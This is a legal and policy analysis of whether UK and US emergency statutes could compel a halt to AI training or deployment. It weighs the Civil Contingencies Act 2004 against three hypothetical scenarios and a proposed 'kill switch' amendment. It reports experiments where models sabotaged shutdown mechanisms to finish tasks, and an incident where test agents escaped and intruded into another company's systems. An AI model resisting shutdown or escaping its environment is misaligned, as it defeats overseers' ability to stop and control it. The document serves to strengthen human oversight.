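# Can general emergency laws halt an AI system? Legal analyses of civil-contingency, disaster and defence-production statutes

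## What halting an AI system requires of the law

A general emergency statute, which lawyers also call an all-hazards statute, gives a government extra powers in a serious emergency, whatever its cause. Legislatures write these laws with floods, epidemics, fuel shortages and wars in mind. Britain has the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The United States divides these powers among several statutes, including the Defense Production Act, which President Truman signed in 1950 amid worries about supplies for the Korean War. According to a 2026 Courthouse News explainer, American governments have since used the act for domestic emergency preparedness and for recovery from natural disasters and terrorist attacks.

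Legal and policy writers now ask whether a government could use general emergency laws, which were not drafted for artificial intelligence, to issue a halt order, meaning a legally binding instruction to stop training, running or offering an AI system. Few such powers exist specifically for AI. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) surveyed forty instruments of AI governance across the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in seven. Britain had no AI-specific legislation when the House of Lords Library briefed peers for a debate in January 2026, although official guidance to British regulators calls it vital to be able to intervene in an AI system's operations and potentially interrupt them. In many countries, an official who wanted to stop a system quickly would therefore have to start from older, more general law.

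### Why emergency laws list harms

Britain's earlier emergency statutes show the problem with a narrow definition. The Civil Defence Act 1948 dealt only with hostile attack by a foreign power. The Emergency Powers Act 1920 applied only when something interfered with transport or with supplies of food, water, fuel or light, and so deprived people of the "essentials of life". An epidemic that did not disrupt supplies or transport would have fallen outside both. Parliament repealed the two Acts in 2004 and, as the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* set out, adopted a much broader definition of an emergency.

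The 2004 Act covers any event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or to the environment. The harms that count as damage to human welfare are loss of life, illness or injury, homelessness, damage to property, and disruption of money, food, water, energy, fuel, communications, transport or health services. The list mentions neither floods nor AI because it covers harms, not their causes. Bolton Council's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Short Guide* says the definition "focuses on the consequences of emergencies". A minister therefore has to identify the harm, and its source is secondary.

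The Act mostly defines emergencies by the harm they threaten, but for threats to national security it names two causes, war and terrorism. The list of harms to human welfare is closed, though a minister can add a newly essential service to it if both Houses of Parliament first approve a draft of the change. The Act does not define "serious damage" any further, a point made in the Scottish guidance on Ready Scotland.

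A statute that defines an emergency by its consequences spares the legislature from having to foresee every technology. It also requires whoever uses the power to show that the thing they want to stop is causing, or threatens to cause, a harm the statute lists. That link is obvious for a rising river, but establishing it for a partly trained AI model takes test results, expert judgment and quite possibly an argument with the company that built it.

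### What such a law supplies

Legislatures usually grant officials wide emergency powers in advance, but set a trigger, a time limit and a review afterwards. The trigger is the set of facts or findings that the law requires before officials may use a power.

In Britain, ministers can make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws, under Part 2 of the 2004 Act without a prior vote in Parliament. They must be satisfied that an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, and that the new provision is necessary, urgent and proportionate. According to the Cabinet Office's notes, the regulations can allow property to be requisitioned or confiscated, create criminal offences for disobedience and modify other Acts. They lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after thirty days in any case, although ministers can make new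 ones. Ministers must also have regard to the courts' ability to hear challenges during the emergency.

Other countries structure their emergency laws differently. The Defense Production Act, for instance, is itself time-limited, and Congress has extended it many times, as a 2026 analysis in Lawfare notes. Another common presumption is that governments should use ordinary law first. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) describes emergency regulations as a last resort, and reports that British governments have never made any under the 2004 Act because they have typically relied on laws for particular sectors, such as energy or water.

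### What there is to stop, and who can stop it

A training run, the computing process that produces an AI model, often lasts weeks or months and uses large numbers of specialised chips. The chips and the data centres that house them are together called compute. The run produces a file of weights, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes as the billions of numbers that make up a model and that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy.

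Deployment means making the trained model available to the public, to customers or within the developer's own organisation. Some developers keep the weights on servers they control, and customers send requests over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, a practice known as open weights. The developer then cannot withdraw the model, because the copies run on other people's machines.

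While an AI system is running in a data centre, several companies can physically stop it. The developer can end the training run or close the service. A cloud provider, which rents out computing power, can shut the developer's account. The data centre's operator can disconnect the machines, and the electricity supplier can cut the power. The further a company is from the developer, the more its intervention disrupts other systems. A developer can switch off one model and leave the rest running, whereas a power cut may also make a hospital's records unavailable if they are stored in the same building. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) reserves the shutdown of power infrastructure for the most serious class of incident, in which governments would accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse.

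Perez describes experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs for certain models. The set-ups were artificial, so the results do not show how often this happens in ordinary use, but they suggest that typing an instruction to the model is a poor way to carry out a halt order. Perez points out that a model's output does nothing until conventional software executes it, so revoking a password or severing a connection works whatever the model produces. However, control over those passwords and connections is often divided among many firms, and stopping the activity at one point may leave it running at another.

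Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, distinguish the power to restrict training from the power to restrict the running of finished models. Limits on training matter much less once a dangerous model exists. They think shutting down a system confined to data centres would be fairly straightforward technically. They are unsure that any method would work on a system that has spread across personal computers, and their ideas for further study include shutting down parts of the electrical grid.

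### The case against relying on emergency law, and the reply

Critics say general emergency statutes are too uncertain, too slow, too narrow and too easy to litigate. They often make these complaints together, but evidence for one does little to support the others.

It is unclear whether a dangerous AI system would legally count as an emergency. Britain has never made emergency regulations under the 2004 Act, so there are no court rulings on them to consult. Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, told TIME in 2025 that ministers might be "scrambling to find levers" when they needed action within hours. Perez also worries that some catastrophes would unfold too quickly for courts or agencies to build a record.

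Critics call these powers too narrow because lawmakers designed them for physical goods and familiar industries. The Lawfare analysis makes this criticism of the Defense Production Act, arguing that its main powers of compulsion were designed for "steel mills and tank factories". Some experts cited by Courthouse News thought that the government's proposed use of the Act against the AI company Anthropic would be unprecedented and could bring legal challenges. Both comments arose from a dispute over a company's safety guardrails, in which no one proposed halting a model, so they apply to halt orders only by analogy. The Lawfare analysis also stresses that the legal answer depends entirely on what the government demands.

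The opposing view is that broad laws already cover AI and that governments lack only the planning to use them. This view is easier to piece together from several sources than to find in one. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Defense Production Act as one of the most important potential tools for governing AI and suggests that its more extraordinary powers might suit an emergency. But CSET also wants the statute updated, which concedes part of the critics' case. The Cabinet Office calls Britain's framework "robust", but it bases that judgment mainly on how well local services prepare and work together, so the judgment is weak evidence about the untried powers in Part 2. The Cabinet Office also reports a recommendation from Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19 that the government consider using Part 2 as an interim framework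 in the early stages of a serious emergency, until Parliament can pass something more specific. The government could in principle do the same in an AI emergency.

Much of the writing on preparedness fits this view without arguing for it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report commissioned by the British government, calls for emergency response protocols. According to the House of Lords Library's summary, its main recommendations concern agreed definitions, escalation procedures and containment measures that developers prepare in advance. Chatham House, writing in 2026 about international bodies, also favours ready-made arrangements that institutions can activate when a crisis relates to their mandate.

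The two camps disagree about what would be missing on the day. If ministers have no legal authority, rehearsals will not supply it, and their call to a data centre is only a request. If they do have authority, but nobody has drafted the order or found out whom to serve it on, a new Act of Parliament may not save much time. (Perez's study of past AI incidents draws a similar line, between missing authority and missing technical means.)

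### Five questions for any statute

Perez argues that stopping an AI system is an institutional practice, of which a button is only one part. Any working arrangement has to settle what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. For an existing statute, these concerns and the critics' complaints reduce to five questions.

1. Do the facts meet the trigger? This covers the wording of the law and also the proof. The developer will usually hold most of the evidence about its own model, and may read it differently from the government.
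2. Does the power reach the right party? Reach means the persons, property and places that a power can lawfully bind. A power to requisition property might cover a data centre and still leave it unclear whether an official can tell a developer's engineers to end a training run.
3. How fast can it act? The clock starts at the first credible warning and stops when the machines do. Legal advice, consultation, drafting and delivery of the order all fall in between.
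4. What compels obedience? The answer may be a criminal penalty, a fine, seizure of equipment or a court injunction. A company may also comply because it wants to stay on good terms with the government, but then the statute has not done the work.
5. Would the order survive in court? This is its durability. In judicial review a court examines whether a government act was lawful. Interim relief is a court order that suspends the act, or compels obedience to it, until the court decides the case. A judge who suspends a halt order for two weeks lets a training run continue for two weeks, whichever side wins in the end.

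Speed and breadth can both make an order to halt an AI system harder to defend in court. An order that officials issue within an hour will probably rest on thinner findings than one they prepare over a month, which gives the company more to challenge. A broadly worded order is more likely to cover every copy of a system, but it is harder to defend as proportionate.

### Three reference scenarios

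A statute may do well in one kind of emergency and badly in another, so it helps to fix the facts.

Scenario A is a training run in a domestic data centre. Officials conclude from tests on the unfinished model that it is dangerous. The machines, the staff and the company are all within the country, and any of the firms described above could stop the run. The hard part is meeting the legal trigger for emergency powers, because the model has not yet harmed anyone and the developer may dispute the tests. The halt may also have to last, because the danger does not subside by itself as a flood does. A developer that has saved its progress can restart the run on the day the order lapses.

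In scenario B, a domestically hosted model is disrupting essential services, such as payments or hospital systems. The harm is obvious and officials must act quickly. The scenario assumes they know which model is responsible and where it is running, which is optimistic. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from an internal test at OpenAI, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. According to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. During those four days, a government with full legal powers over OpenAI might not have known to use them.

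Scenario C involves the same harm as scenario B, but the model is hosted abroad or runs from open weights. If a foreign company hosts it, the government could address an order to that company, but the company may have no staff or property in the country against which to enforce it. The government could ask domestic network operators to block the traffic, but the model would keep running. With open weights, there may be no single operator anywhere. Officials could order domestic data centres to remove the copies they can find, but anyone who had kept the file could start another.

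## Britain's Civil Contingencies Act and the claim that ministers lack the levers

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience published *Preparing for AI Security Incidents* on 30 September 2025, according to a copy of its web page in Longterm Wiki's *AI*. Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a briefing from the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes the report's central finding that the British government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that ministers would have to rely on "20- or 50 year-old legislation" not written with AI in mind.

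The report makes 34 proposals, which the Centre hoped to see in the government's long-delayed AI bill. During a crisis, ministers could demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. At other times, companies would have to report serious incidents and officials would hold regular exercises. According to Gevao, the Centre wants these measures partly because major incidents are becoming more likely as AI grows more powerful and more widely used, because the present safeguards are mostly voluntary promises by companies and therefore "imperfect and fragile", and because Covid-19 showed why governments should prepare for unlikely disasters. Shaffer Shane told TIME that Britain seems unlikely to regulate the models themselves as the European Union does, so more dangerous models will be in wide use than anyone would want, and the government should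 prepare for the consequences.

Shaffer Shane told TIME that old laws are "not necessarily going to be the best approach", which is milder than the report's finding. A law can be a poor approach and still give ministers the power they need in an emergency. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act, which was twenty years old when the report came out, is the place to check for that power.

### Which harms count

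Under section 19 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, Part 2 applies only when serious damage threatens the United Kingdom, one of its four nations or an English region. The definition in Part 1, which governs planning by councils and emergency services, requires only a threat to "a place". Trouble at one hospital could therefore be an emergency for local planners but too small for Part 2.

Scenario B, in which a model running in Britain is disrupting essential services, fits the definition easily. A model that stops hospitals from treating patients disrupts health services and may cause deaths, both of which are listed harms. The list also includes "disruption of a system of communication". The Act does not define that phrase, and section 19 does not limit it to telephones or post, so on an ordinary reading it covers a model that disables email, mobile networks or the internet links between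 hospitals.

It is a little less certain that the list covers payment failures. It includes disruption of "a supply of money", but section 22, which sets out what regulations may protect, mentions a supply of money and the activities of banks separately. A developer's lawyers could argue that a failure of card payments disrupts the activities of banks but not a supply of money. In a serious outage the argument would probably fail, because people who cannot pay cannot buy food or fuel, and because banks settle payments by sending messages over a system of communication.

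The same comparison shows a gap in the Act's definition of an emergency. Regulations under section 22 may protect the work of Parliament and of public bodies generally, but disruption of that work is not among the harms that create an emergency. A model that only corrupted tax records or court files might not qualify. Nor would one that stole personal data on a vast scale without interrupting anything. Loss of human control over a model is not a listed harm either, so ministers would have to connect it to deaths, damage or disruption. Ministers can add services to the list, but that power is little use once a crisis has begun, because both Houses must first approve a draft. Ministers would have an easier case if a terrorist group were using the model, because terrorism need only threaten serious damage to the country's security.

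In practice, officials may reserve the Act for more severe emergencies than its text requires. The Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus* describes the Act as intended for a "catastrophic emergency". Part 2 does not use the word "catastrophic", and a judge would start from the words "serious damage".

### A training run that has harmed nobody

Scenario A, the dangerous training run in a British data centre, is harder. Section 21 requires the emergency to be at least "about to occur". A developer would say that a model still in training has hurt no one, and that harm that might follow months later is not about to happen.

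Section 19 defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage, so an emergency can exist even if the damage never comes. This objection confuses the emergency with the damage. A cracked dam above a town is an emergency while the dam still holds. Likewise, if a partly trained model already threatens serious damage, an emergency is occurring, and officials do not have to forecast the date of the first injury. Section 19 also sets no minimum probability. The situation must threaten serious damage, but it is enough that it "may cause" one of the listed harms.

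The developer would argue that an unfinished model on a closed server threatens nobody until someone decides to release it or it gets out. On that view, the emergency is at most approaching, and the Act doesn't specify how many days away it can be and still count.

The case for an emergency would depend largely on what the tests had found. Ministers would have a good case if the tests showed that the model could break out of the developer's network, or that the developer's own staff were already using it for work that touches outside systems, because the threat would then already exist. If the tests showed only that the finished product would help a customer make a weapon after its release in three months, ministers would struggle to make the case on either reading. No court has ruled on the point.

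The Act's drafting gives ministers some help, because the person making the regulations need only be "satisfied" that the conditions hold. In *Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK*, Moosavian, Walker and Blick (2021) object that the Act does not expressly require the minister's view to be reasonable, and they recall *Liversidge v Anderson*, the wartime case about detention on a minister's say-so. Modern judges would still expect evidence that could rationally support the decision.

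Part 2 does not solve the problem of getting that evidence. The government's AI Security Institute studies dangerous capabilities in models, but Ritchie notes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that it cannot compel companies to deal with it. Emergency regulations could force a developer to hand over its test results, but ministers cannot make those regulations until they are satisfied that there is an emergency, and they may need the test results to be satisfied. Part 1 of the Act has rules on sharing information, but they bind only the bodies listed in a schedule, such as councils, police forces, power networks, telephone companies and airports. The schedule has no category for AI developers. The Centre's complaint is well founded here, and its proposal for compulsory incident reports addresses a gap that no reading of Part 2 can close.

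### Urgency, and why ministers did not use the Act for Covid-19

Ministers must also be satisfied that new rules are necessary and urgently needed. Under section 21, new rules can be necessary even if an older law might work, provided that relying on that law would risk serious delay, ministers cannot find out in time whether it applies, or it might not be effective enough. This weakens part of the critics' case. If government lawyers cannot tell within hours whether an older power covers an AI developer, their uncertainty is itself a reason for using Part 2.

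Urgency is the stricter condition, and officials are known to have applied it in any detail to only one major threat, Covid-19. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Covid-19 and the Civil Contingencies Act (2004)* (2025) reproduces advice from 27 February 2020, in which the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, recommended against using the Act. The Secretariat called the pandemic a "rising tide" event, one that the government could see coming, and expected about eight weeks' notice of the peak. That left time to pass a bill, so a court might decide that the need for regulations had not been urgent and strike them down.

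The Secretariat had other worries as well. Parliament would have to approve the regulations again every month, and might have to come back from its Easter recess to do so. The measures would be needed for so long that an Act would probably be necessary in the end anyway. And a first use of the powers would be controversial, since people might take it for an overreaction or for a sign that the government had failed to prepare. (The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The history of emergency legislation and the COVID-19 crisis* (2020) likewise mentions the challenges that any government would face if it declared a state of emergency.)

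Politicians gave different explanations in public for not using the Act. On 19 March 2020 Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, told MPs that the problem "was known about early enough" not to qualify as an emergency under the Act. In November Boris Johnson, then prime minister, said the Act was unavailable where other powers existed, and the Public Health Act 1984 already supplied them. The government later told a parliamentary committee that the 2004 Act was a last resort for when Parliament could not pass a bill in time.

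Moosavian and colleagues reject all three explanations. They argue that no rule in the Act excludes a foreseeable crisis, and that such a rule would make little sense alongside Part 1, which obliges public bodies to plan for emergencies. Nor does the existence of another law rule out using the Act, since under section 21 it also matters whether that law would be effective enough. They suspect that ministers preferred laws with weaker parliamentary oversight. They also cite a report that Daniel Greenberg, the lawyer who advises the Speaker of the Commons, thought the Act's powers "absolutely appropriate for the current emergency".

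Moosavian and colleagues read the Act's text more convincingly than Rees-Mogg and Johnson do, and they cite figures that weaken the Secretariat's point about urgency. By 16 November 2020 ministers had made 67 sets of pandemic regulations under the Public Health Act's urgent procedure, which allowed them to act before Parliament had voted. Having claimed urgency under that Act, the government could not easily have denied it under the 2004 Act. Still, this does not prove that the 2004 Act was the best tool. A legal report published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) rejects the idea that the Act would generally suit public health emergencies. It favours a framework that Parliament designs in advance for health threats, with further Acts to fill unforeseen gaps. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants a similar framework for AI.

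Johnson's explanation has little force against a halt order, because Britain has no AI equivalent of the Public Health Act, although narrower laws may reach parts of an AI business. The Secretariat's reasoning matters a good deal in scenario A, because a training run that will last another six weeks is, like the pandemic, a "rising tide" emergency. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act, which runs to more than 340 pages, in seven days, and a bill to halt one training run could be far shorter. If the danger is more than a week or two away, lawyers who followed the 2020 advice would tell ministers to ask Parliament for a new law.

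This means that the earlier officials spot a dangerous run, the weaker their case for using emergency powers. They could answer that waiting is risky because the weights might leak during the week that a bill takes, and a leaked copy can't be recalled. The government had also begun drafting its Covid bill by late February 2020, about three weeks before introducing it. An AI bill drafted from scratch might not be ready in time, which would make the need for regulations more urgent.

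The Secretariat's strictest point came from official guidance. The passage it quoted requires ministers to fast-track a bill through Parliament, if they can, instead of making emergency regulations. Section 21 contains no such rule. It compares emergency regulations with existing laws, which do not include bills. A judge might well consider the chance of passing a bill quickly when assessing urgency, but the government wrote the guidance and can rewrite it.

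### What ministers could order

The King normally makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, a formal order that he approves at a meeting of the Privy Council. If arranging one would cause serious delay, section 20 allows a senior minister (the prime minister, any Secretary of State or a Treasury commissioner) to make the regulations alone. The UK Police Law Blog describes this as the route for an emergency that leaves no time to assemble the Council. The regulations must begin with a statement that specifies the emergency and declares that the legal conditions for making them are met and that they are appropriate, proportionate and compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. Ministers should consult the devolved governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but they can skip this when time is short, and failing to consult does not invalidate the regulations.

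Section 22 lets the regulations do anything an Act of Parliament could do, within the limits in section 23. They can provide for property to be taken or destroyed, with or without compensation, and can override other Acts. The other listed powers that matter most for an AI system are to prohibit "other specified activities", which could include training or running a named model, and to let a minister or an official issue directions, "whether written or oral".

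Regulations under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act could give a minister the power to direct anyone who controls the model, the machines or the power supply. The minister could then order a developer's engineers to end a training run, as well as have the building seized, and could give the order by telephone. The criticism that emergency laws cover only physical goods therefore has little force against this Act.

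Once an emergency exists, ministers can already use section 22 to give themselves temporary versions of the three emergency powers that the Centre asked for (to obtain information, direct companies and restrict access to models). The Centre's proposal would make these powers permanent and visible, with definitions and penalties designed for AI companies.

The Act is harder to apply in Scenario C, where the model is hosted abroad or runs from open weights. Under section 19, the emergency may arise outside the United Kingdom, so a model running in another country can meet the trigger. The regulations have a narrower reach, because section 23 requires them to specify which parts of the United Kingdom they apply to. Ministers could forbid British companies to host the model, require network operators to block it and make it an offence to run a copy at home. They could probably also prohibit a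 foreign company from supplying the model to people in Britain, but they might be unable to enforce the ban.

### Penalties

The Act's text provides only weak means of enforcement. Regulations can create offences of disobeying a rule or a direction, or of obstructing an official. But under section 23, only the lower criminal courts can try these offences, and the maximum sentence is three months in prison and a fine at level 5 on the standard scale, a set of maximum fines that British statutes share.

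A level 5 fine is still capped at £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The same cap applied in England and Wales until 2015, when magistrates gained the power to impose unlimited fines for most such offences. A developer with annual revenue of £10 billion would take in £5,000 about every sixteen seconds. A court in England or Wales could impose a much larger fine, but only after a prosecution and trial, long after the training run had finished.

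The short prison term may worry individuals more than companies. An engineer or data centre manager who receives a direct order has little reason to risk a criminal record for an employer. The threat is weaker for an executive abroad, partly because extradition treaties commonly cover only offences that carry at least a year in prison.

Fines are also the least important tool for stopping an AI system. If the developer refused to shut it down, officials could direct the data centre or cloud provider to cut it off, or requisition the equipment. Regulations can give powers to courts, so they might let ministers ask the High Court for an injunction. A company that ignored one would be in contempt of court, which the three-month limit would not cover because it applies only to offences that the regulations create. Nobody has tried this route, and a judge might ask whether ministers were using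 it to get round the limit.

### Hours and days

The Act sets no minimum period between the first warning and a binding order. The days in the table come from the Act, but the hours are estimates because nobody has used the procedure.

| When | What happens | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First 6 to 24 hours | Lawyers draft the regulations and a senior minister signs them | In scenario A the developer disputes the tests; in scenario B nobody knows which model is responsible |
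| Within an hour or so of signing | Officials telephone the developer or the data centre with a direction | The person who answers has no control over the machines |
| As soon as reasonably practicable | A minister lays the regulations before Parliament | Ministers must defend evidence that they may want to keep secret |
| Within 5 days of making | Both Houses meet, if they were on a longer break | Party managers lack time to secure a majority |
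| 7 days from laying | The regulations lapse unless both Houses have approved them | One House refuses |
| 30 days from making | The regulations lapse in any case | The danger remains and ministers must begin again |

Section 20 allows ministers to make a legal order within hours, which is the speed that Shaffer Shane thought they might need. That is quick enough for scenario B if officials know where to send the order. It is less clear whether anyone in government could draft one that fast. The Act doesn't stop ministers from preparing a draft in advance, much as they prepared the Covid bill before deciding whether to introduce it. But the Cabinet Office discourages this by telling planners at every level not to assume that emergency powers will be available. That advice is sensible for a council preparing for floods, but in an AI crisis, where Part 2 may be the only law that fits, it could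 leave ministers without a draft order when they need one.

The thirty-day limit is a bigger obstacle in scenario A. Ministers can make new regulations when the old ones lapse, but to keep a training run halted for a year they would need thirteen sets, each with its own votes in both Houses. They would have to show each time that the need was urgent, and by the fourth month a court might reasonably ask why Parliament had not passed an Act. Ministers can use Part 2 to halt a run for a month or two while Parliament considers what to do, but not to maintain a lasting ban.

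Emergency regulations lapse after thirty days, but under section 26 the lapse does not affect anything already done under them. If officials had lawfully confiscated or destroyed the stored copies of a half-trained model, the developer could not load the file and resume training when the regulations lapsed. Destroying the copies would be more certain to work than confiscating them, but much harder to justify.

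### In court

Emergency regulations are secondary legislation, meaning law that ministers make under powers from Parliament. Judges can strike it down, unlike an Act. Section 30 classes the regulations as subordinate legislation for the purposes of the Human Rights Act 1998, even where they amend an Act. As Moosavian and colleagues explain, a court can annul regulations that it finds incompatible with the European Convention, but it could only declare an Act incompatible and leave it in force.

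Moosavian and colleagues nevertheless think regulations under the 2004 Act are less open to challenge than either the Coronavirus Act or regulations under the Public Health Act. The comparison with the Public Health Act is persuasive, because several eminent lawyers doubted whether it authorised a national lockdown, and section 22 of the 2004 Act is much broader. The claim about the Coronavirus Act is difficult to accept, since no court can quash an Act of Parliament. The Secretariat's view that a bill was the safer choice is more convincing.

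A developer would have three obvious arguments: that there was no emergency, that the need was not urgent, and that the order was out of proportion to the danger. It would probably add a human rights claim, because the Convention protects companies' property too. The first two arguments would be weak in scenario B but serious in scenario A, where the government might have to prove its case with test results that the developer had produced and interpreted differently.

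Ministers could improve their chances by issuing a narrower order. Pausing one named training run, while letting the developer keep its saved progress and continue its other business, would delay the company by some weeks. Confiscating a data centre would do the company far more harm and would also hurt the building's other customers. Here the thirty-day limit helps the government, since a short interference is easier to defend as proportionate.

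Part 2 does not prevent a court from suspending the regulations before a full hearing, or specify when it should do so. A judge considering interim relief would presumably weigh the lost training time against the harm ministers feared. Few judges would want to restart a potentially dangerous model after one afternoon's argument, though this is a guess. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's document records that the Secretariat saw "real uncertainty" in how the courts would approach an Act that nobody had used.

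### What is forbidden and what is only untried

Preparation cannot remove the Act's limits on emergency regulations, which only Parliament can change. The regulations cannot create an offence punishable by more than three months in prison, last longer than thirty days, change criminal procedure, or amend the Human Rights Act or Part 2 of the Act. They also cannot ban strikes or conscript anyone into military service. The limits on sentences and duration would matter in an AI case, but none of the prohibitions protects a data centre, an AI developer or a model from the regulations.

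The other doubts exist because the Act's emergency powers have not been used. Nobody knows whether a judge would accept that an unfinished model is a situation that threatens serious damage, how close a danger must be before the need to act is urgent, or whether an order given by telephone would be upheld if a company challenged it. Ministers could reduce some of this uncertainty without new legislation by publishing guidance on AI emergencies, preparing draft regulations and working out whom they would call, but only a court can settle what the Act means.

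The Centre's finding that the government lacks the necessary powers is therefore too broad. In scenario B the Act gives ministers strong grounds to act, powers of almost unlimited scope and a procedure that takes only hours. The finding is fairer for scenario A, where the Act can reasonably be read to grant the power but the 2020 advice weighs against using it. It is fairest for the period before any emergency, when ministers need information that they cannot compel anyone to provide. Supporters of a new law could add that ministers should not depend on a power that officials regard as a last resort and have avoided for more than twenty years. Computer Weekly reported in 2026 on proposals, which the government had not endorsed, for a separate emergency power to turn off data centres or AI systems.

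### The review of 2026

Earlier reviews had not called for change. According to Moosavian and colleagues, the 2017 review found no need for major reform and took the fact that nobody had used Part 2 as a sign that planning under Part 1 and the safeguards in Part 2 were working. The UK government (2022) again described the emergency powers as a way to "react quickly" in the most serious emergencies.

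The Covid-19 Inquiry reopened the question by asking the government to consider adjusting the Act's time limits and its "triple lock", the name officials give to the conditions for making regulations. The phrase does not appear in the Act, and accounts of it differ. In 2020 the Secretariat described the third lock as urgency together with the inadequacy of existing law. In 2026 the Cabinet Office placed urgency in the second lock and made proportionality the third. Johnson thought that one of the locks was the absence of any other power. The people who would operate the law have created some of the uncertainty about it by describing its conditions inconsistently.

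The UK government agreed to the review, which is due before Parliament by March 2027. It promised to examine how Part 2 would apply to pandemics and "other whole-of-system crises", and to revise the guidance on emergency powers based on its findings. Revising the guidance may matter more for AI than any amendment to the Act. The guidance contains the instruction to prefer a fast-tracked bill, which was a major reason the Act was not used in 2020, and ministers can change it without a vote.

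The Cabinet Office collected views from 14 July to 4 October 2026 and promised to respond within twelve weeks. It asked whether the definition of an emergency matched respondents' understanding, and whether more operators of critical infrastructure should have duties under the Act. On Part 2, it asked whether the triple lock was still appropriate and whether the arrangements for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland worked. Neither Part 2 question mentioned AI. Respondents could raise a halt order in the box for other comments, which had a 250-word limit.

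## The British Parliament's 2026 argument over a shutdown power

While officials reviewed the Civil Contingencies Act, MPs and peers argued over whether ministers needed a separate power to shut down AI. They proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which updates 2018 rules on protecting the computer systems behind services such as energy, water, transport and health. The government introduced the bill in November 2025, the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026 and a Lords committee began work on it on 1 September, according to UK Parliament's list of the bill's stages.

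The Bill would regulate data centres above a certain size as essential services, which makes it relevant to AI even though the government did not design it with AI in mind. As introduced, it set the threshold at one megawatt of computing equipment, or ten for a company's private site. Any data centre that could host a large training run would far exceed both. The Bill would therefore give ministers a defined legal relationship with the owners of the buildings where AI runs, and supporters of a shutdown power tried to build on that relationship.

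### New clause 12

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the power in an amendment, new clause 12. A campaign group helped, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026) lists eleven co-sponsors: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent.

The clause nicknamed the "kill switch" would have let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems. *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Westminster Brief's transcript of the Commons debate, includes the full text. The clause was less direct than its nickname suggests, because even if Parliament had passed it in June, nobody could have used it to shut anything down until ministers had written the regulations and taken them through Parliament.

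The Secretary of State would have needed "reasonable grounds to believe" that an important computer system was compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The AI didn't have to be acting on its own, so an attack by human hackers using an AI system would have counted.

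New clause 12 set a harder test than the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Under the Act, a minister need only be "satisfied" that a situation threatens serious damage. The clause required objective grounds, which a judge could check against the evidence. It also required an existing compromise and a larger-scale danger. A narrower trigger is a strange choice if the drafters thought the one in existing law was too narrow. A government that had to defend its order in court might well prefer the older law, although the new clause named AI and so would have spared government lawyers an argument about whether an AI incident is an emergency at all.

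The clause also seems to miss scenario A, the dangerous training run. It covered only AI systems "used or deployed" by a data centre, which it defined as systems made available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to the providers of essential services. That definition excludes a half-trained model, a finished model that only the developer's staff can use, and a model that a criminal gang runs privately on rented machines.

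The drafters had evidently thought about training, because another part of the clause would have required data centres used for training to install shutdown equipment. Ministers would also have had to report to Parliament every six months on the causes of AI emergencies, including the development of "superintelligent AI". The drafters may have left training out of the trigger as a compromise to win support, or by mistake. Once a released model had caused an emergency, though, the power would have extended to unspecified "data centres", so a minister could perhaps have closed the site where the same company was training its next model.

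### What the drafters thought was missing

Much of new clause 12 deals with preparation. Data centre operators would have had to install whatever equipment a shutdown required, keep a secure line open to the Secretary of State and hold regular emergency exercises. Planning and licensing authorities would have had to take account of government guidance on helping operators to comply. Breaking the rules on preparation would have been an offence.

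General emergency law is a poor substitute for a law requiring data centres to prepare for a shutdown in advance. Ministers can make emergency regulations within hours, but rewiring a data centre takes longer, and Part 2 of the 2004 Act gives them no power to order such work before an emergency exists. An operator that has never practised isolating one customer's machines may have to choose between doing nothing and cutting off every customer. The case for a new law is much stronger for advance preparation than for the power to order a shutdown.

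Enforcement was less well thought out. The clause did not make it an offence to disobey a shutdown order. Officials could have closed premises or switched off systems themselves, but only if they reasonably believed that the operator had broken the rules on preparation or might be about to. An operator with perfect equipment and a full record of exercises could have refused the order without committing any offence in the clause, although ministers might have closed that gap when they wrote the regulations.

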